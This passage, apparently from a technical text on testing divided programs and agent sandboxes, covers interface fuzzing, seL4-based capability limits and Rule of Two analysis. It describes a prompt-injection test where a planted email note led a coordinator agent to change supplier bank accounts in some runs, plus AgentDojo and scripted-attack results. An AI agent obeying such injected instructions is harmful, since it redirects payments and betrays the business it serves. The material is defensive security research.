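For each process, the list records what each open descriptor refers to, which sockets the process can reach, its user and group IDs, its system-call filter, the paths it may write to and the requests each helper will accept from it. The test starts the program, waits until each process is ready for untrusted data, and fails if it finds anything that isn't on the list. It should check again after the program has done some work, since many libraries open files only when they first need them. On Linux, `/proc/PID/fd` and `/proc/PID/status` supply much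 of the information. Descriptor numbers can change from run to run, so the test should compare the objects they refer to.

A developer who needs a new right has to add it to the list, and the reviewer will see the change. A missing right is less dangerous than an extra one, but it can break the program, so the ordinary tests should also run with every limit switched on.

Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed 211 research works on dividing programs and 61 divided programs in real use. In 60 of the 61, developers chose and maintained the boundaries by hand. The exception was Firefox's sandboxing of libraries, which grew out of a research project. They call for tools that keep a division safe over years of maintenance, and for fuzzing designed for divided programs.

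### Sending malformed messages

Testers can check whether the git helper applies its rules by having a stand-in for the escaped process request a forbidden branch. An attacker may instead send a message that crashes the helper or corrupts its memory. Testers can search for such messages by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs and watching for failures.

To fuzz a channel, a tester can record valid messages from a normal session and then change lengths, counts and other values. The fuzzer should also skip, repeat and reorder requests, attach descriptors that the receiver doesn't expect, and close the connection halfway through. Both ends need testing if an attacker could take control of either one.

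*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) presents ConfFuzz, a fuzzer for programs that developers might want to divide. It treats one component, such as an image library, as fully compromised and the code around it as the victim, or the reverse. The two parts still run in one process. Whenever one calls the other, ConfFuzz intercepts the call and may alter its arguments, its return value or the memory they share. It might replace an address with an invalid one, or a length with the largest possible number. A memory checker detects the resulting crashes, and ConfFuzz then searches for the smallest set of alterations that still causes each one.

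The study covered 25 applications in 39 arrangements, each with a different component or direction of attack. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct flaws across 36 of the arrangements. Eight arrangements placed something sensitive, such as encryption keys, inside a protected component. In all eight, a compromised caller could make the component read from an address the caller chose.

The number of flaws had almost no relation to the number of functions in an interface. The Apache web server's interface to its Markdown module has one function, yet ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there. That function passes the module a structure with more than 75 fields, most of them memory addresses, and many of these lead to further structures inside the server. The module relies on a separate Markdown library, whose interface has four functions that exchange much simpler data. ConfFuzz found less than a fifth as many flaws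 with the boundary around the library instead. The `su` program sends log entries to an audit library and gets nothing back that could corrupt it, and ConfFuzz found no flaws in that interface.

Checks on individual values cannot fix every interface. Several research systems isolate OpenSSL's encryption code so that the rest of a program can't read its keys. The internal encryption function accepts three addresses, for the input, the output and the key. An attacker outside the protected component can pass the secret key's address as the input, along with the address of a key they already know. The function then encrypts the secret key and returns a result the attacker can decrypt. The component has become a confused deputy, and checking each address separately would not prevent this because all three are valid. The component would have to keep track of where its keys are and reject any input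 or output that overlaps them.

Lefeuvre and colleagues also found a flaw about ten years old in a division already in use, between the Nginx web server's privileged master process and its less privileged workers. When a worker crashes, the master releases any locks the worker held in shared memory. A compromised worker could corrupt a lock and then crash, making the master write to an address the worker had chosen. The damage was small because the master would overwrite only bytes that matched the worker's process ID, but the flaw was in clean-up code that a test of ordinary requests would probably not reach.

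Most of these interfaces were inside programs whose developers had never expected one part to attack another, and the components shared memory freely, so the figure of 629 does not describe deployed sandboxes in general. OpenSSH's monitor, by contrast, receives short messages in a format that its developers designed for a hostile sender. The study is better evidence about the risk of adding a boundary to an old program without redesigning what crosses it.

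An interface can be unsafe even if ConfFuzz found no crashes. ConfFuzz did not look for leaked data or check-to-use races, and it exercised only the functions that each application called, which in one arrangement was 3 out of 72.

Lefeuvre and colleagues surveyed published flaws in working systems. Process boundaries had contained code-execution flaws in OpenSSH, Nginx's workers and one of OpenBSD's network daemons, but researchers had also found flaws in the boundaries themselves in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome. Lefeuvre and colleagues predict that boundary flaws will become the main kind if dividing programs becomes common. The practice was still rare. A search of 1,520 widely installed Debian programs found only 56 that developers had divided. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the published cases, because the number of attacks that boundaries stopped without anyone noticing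 is unknown.

### Checking a whole team of agents

The tests so far each cover a single process or channel. Alhindi checked how the rights of several AI agents combine, using the accounts team built on seL4.

The check extends a rule of thumb from Meta called the Rule of Two. The rule concerns three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data, and being able to change or send something. No agent should have all of them. An attacker who can plant text for an agent with all three could make it leak or misuse the data. But the properties may be spread across several agents that pass text to one another, so Alhindi's program examines the team as a whole before it runs:

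1. It reads the system's build files to find out which functions each agent may call, and labels the agent with the properties those functions give it.
2. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if text can pass between them, either directly or through a tool that one writes to and the other reads.
3. It follows the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted input to find R(U), the set of agents that untrusted text can reach.
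4. It does the same for private data to find R(P).
5. It reports a problem if any agent in both R(U) and R(P) can change something or send something out.

This search resembles the one for worst-case reach, but it does not assume that anyone takes over a process, only that text travels along routes the designer approved. The build files also determine which capabilities the kernel grants, so the graph includes every route the agents have unless a part of the system that Alhindi trusts, such as the kernel or a tool, has a flaw.

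| Agent | Reads from outside | Private data | What it can change | Rule of Two alone | Rule of Two in the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier email | None | Nothing | Keeps | Keeps |
| Invoice | Nothing | Orders and receipts | Ledger | Keeps | Breaks |
| Coordinator | Nothing | Bank status | List of payees, ledger, whether agents run | Keeps | Breaks |
| Approval | Nothing | Orders and receipts | Approvals, ledger | Keeps | Breaks |
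| Payment | Nothing | Bank status | Payments, ledger | Keeps | Breaks |

Text from an email can reach the coordinator through the invoice agent. It can also reach the approval and payment agents, because the invoice agent writes notes in a ledger that both read. All five agents would have passed a review that only looked at each agent's own rights.

Alhindi then tested whether the route worked. A malicious email arrived from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving it. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. In one of those runs, it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone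 to the new one.

In a second version of the team, a parser with no language model replaced the email agent and returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. If the two teams had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all seven changes falling in the first team's runs would have been about 0.6%.

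Forty runs without a change are weaker evidence than the parser's design, which has no field that could carry the note. A team with a true failure rate of 7% would still get that result about one time in 18. An attacker can still put a false total or supplier name in the permitted fields, and the check assumes that the parser has no bugs. A parser also can't replace an agent that has to work with the text itself, such as one that summarises customers' complaints. In that case the designer would have to remove links between agents, or make sure that no agent exposed to the text can both see private data and change or send anything.

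The method also requires a complete list of the team's agents in advance. If agents could create new agents while running, the program would have to repeat its analysis each time.

### Prompt injection with fewer functions

Alhindi also used AgentDojo to measure how much a smaller set of rights reduces successful prompt injections. Each AgentDojo case gives an agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data its tools return. Alhindi used two of AgentDojo's four simulated settings, banking and the Slack chat service, and ran their 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one three times each.

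In one configuration, an agent on seL4 could call every function in its setting, and in another it could call only those in AgentDojo's own solution to the task. The model saw the full list of functions in both configurations, so only the agent's capabilities differed.

| Result | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
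| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The agent with every function serves as a control. Attacks on it succeeded about as often as they did without seL4 (52%), so moving an agent to seL4 had little effect until Alhindi also removed functions.

The kernel directly caused only part of the drop. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded in the control runs, the kernel stopped 233 in the restricted runs by blocking a function the attack needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, for instance because the model ignored the hidden instruction that time, and 35 succeeded again. Another 17 attacks succeeded only in the restricted runs.

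Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but it amounts to fewer than four of the 37 tasks, and such a small sample could easily miss a real reduction. Tests of Muruaga's gateway, which works differently, covered 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions that the gateway had held back, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

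The two percentages for successful attacks also depend heavily on the model. Alhindi used only gpt-4o-mini, an older one. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, and those that completed the tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Muruaga cites a larger test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. With a model like these, so few attacks might have succeeded in the control runs that Alhindi could hardly have measured an improvement.

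### An attacker in control of the agent's code

In a second experiment, Alhindi avoided this problem by replacing the model with a script that does the user's task and, once the attacker's instruction appears, makes every call the attacker's goal requires. This is the stand-in test on a larger scale. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases, which confirms that it was a capable attacker.

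| Setting | Attacks that worked with every function | Blocked when only the task's functions remained | Still successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 143 | 97 (68%) | 46 |
| Slack | 105 | 84 (80%) | 21 |
| Both | 248 | 181 (73%) | 67 |

The script succeeded in 27% of these cases and the model-driven attacks in 7%. Much of the difference comes from attacks that the agent's rights allowed but the model failed to carry out. A designer planning for a compromised process should therefore use the 27% figure. A newer model would not change that figure, because the script did not use a model.

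All 67 remaining attacks used only functions that the task needed. The kernel refuses every call to a function the agent does not hold, so an attack that needs any other function fails. A stronger kernel would not stop these 67, because the agent needs the same functions for its task. For example, an agent that pays a bill must hold `send_money`, which is also the only function an attacker needs to make a payment. The two payments differ in the recipient, which the capability does not cover.

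To stop these attacks, a designer has to narrow the function or check its arguments. Kodathala's gateway checks arguments, including recipients. In AgentDojo's banking setting, it blocked all seven calls that agents made on an attacker's behalf. It also blocked one legitimate payment because the user had never paid that recipient. Seven calls are too few to estimate how often the gateway would fail, but the blocked payment is a typical drawback of this kind of rule.

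Muruaga's gateway works with broader kinds of action and takes account of what the agent has already done. To imitate a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. The gateway stopped every attempt to send data or money out, whereas 75% to 100% of these attempts succeeded without it, depending on the setting. Eighteen other attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event when the user had asked for something similar. The other four succeeded because the rules did not forbid reading something and then deleting it.

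Eighteen out of 609 is about 3%. The two studies used different settings and counted different attacks, and Muruaga's simulated attacker acted at a fixed point in each run, so the results don't show that the gateway is nine times as effective as Alhindi's limits.

Alhindi's results are also a best case in one respect, because the permitted functions came from AgentDojo's solutions, so whoever set the limits already knew exactly what each task required. Someone who has to grant functions before knowing what a user will ask would probably grant more, and more attacks could then be carried out using only permitted functions.

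The system ran on an emulated Arm board with a debugging build of seL4 that the kernel's proofs do not cover. Neither experiment attacked the kernel, so they measure only how well the rights fitted the tasks. Alhindi did not measure speed, since timings from an emulator would mean little for real hardware.

### Linux flaws in a system with a smaller kernel

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) asked how much a different kernel would have helped against real flaws. Linux runs file systems, network code and device drivers inside the kernel, while a microkernel such as seL4 runs them in separate processes.

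Biggs, Lee and Heiser took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system that does everything Linux does but runs on seL4, hosting a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. For each flaw, they worked out what an attacker could do to that application. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws lacked enough information to classify.

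| Effect on the application | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the microkernel has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only deny it a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As serious as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a Linux driver for wireless accessories, where a crafted network packet could overwrite kernel memory. On the imagined system, the attacker would control only the driver's process, which the application does not use. One of the five flaws that would be just as serious was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needs access to a shared hardware connection, which an attacker could use to replace the startup software that runs before any kernel.

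Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the 112 flaws would no longer be critical. Some of those would still be serious, however, because 43 of the 112 would still let the attacker read or change data.

The study shows what a division could contain if its designers and developers did everything right. Nobody ran the attacks, because the system did not exist. The study assumes that the application encrypts its data wherever that would help and that each service has only the rights it needs. Biggs and colleagues also count only the flaws that the new design would remove, not any that its services and channels would introduce. Those channels could have flaws of the kind that ConfFuzz found. For example, a compromised file service might send a malformed reply that takes over the application, but the study assumes that the application has no bugs such a reply could exploit.

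Heiser, who helped create seL4, has since given a more cautious account. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) writes that microkernels greatly reduce the amount of code open to attack, but that commercial systems built on them, including QNX, have still had critical flaws.

### When two layers fail together

Designers often put one limit behind another, such as a system-call filter behind limits on files. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%.

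The layers may also have a weakness in common. Landlock and seccomp both run in the Linux kernel, so one kernel flaw can defeat them together. A launcher that switches on both layers could fail to do either. Let p be each layer's total chance of failing, and let c be the chance of a shared cause that defeats both. If the shared cause is absent, each layer fails for reasons of its own with probability

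q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

and the chance that both fail is

P = c + (1 − c)q²

If p is 10% and a shared cause accounts for 5 of those percentage points, q is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. P is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526², also about 5.3%. The pair is now more than five times as likely to fail, even though each layer is as reliable as before.

| Layers | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1% |
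| Two layers with the shared cause | 5.3% |
| Three layers with the same shared cause | 5.0% |
| Two layers after someone removes the shared cause | 0.3% |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely reduces the risk, while removing the weakness reduces it nearly twentyfold. The percentages are illustrative and refer to the chance that a usable flaw exists. An attacker who has found a flaw that defeats every layer may be able to exploit it every time.

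The tester can run the stand-in's attempts against each layer alone by switching off the others. With every layer on, the first may block all the attempts, so the second could be broken for years without failing a test. Testing the layers separately also shows which attempts only one layer blocks. But two layers can both pass and still share an undiscovered flaw. To look for one, a reviewer has to list the code and settings that both layers depend on, starting with the kernel and the program that switches the layers on.
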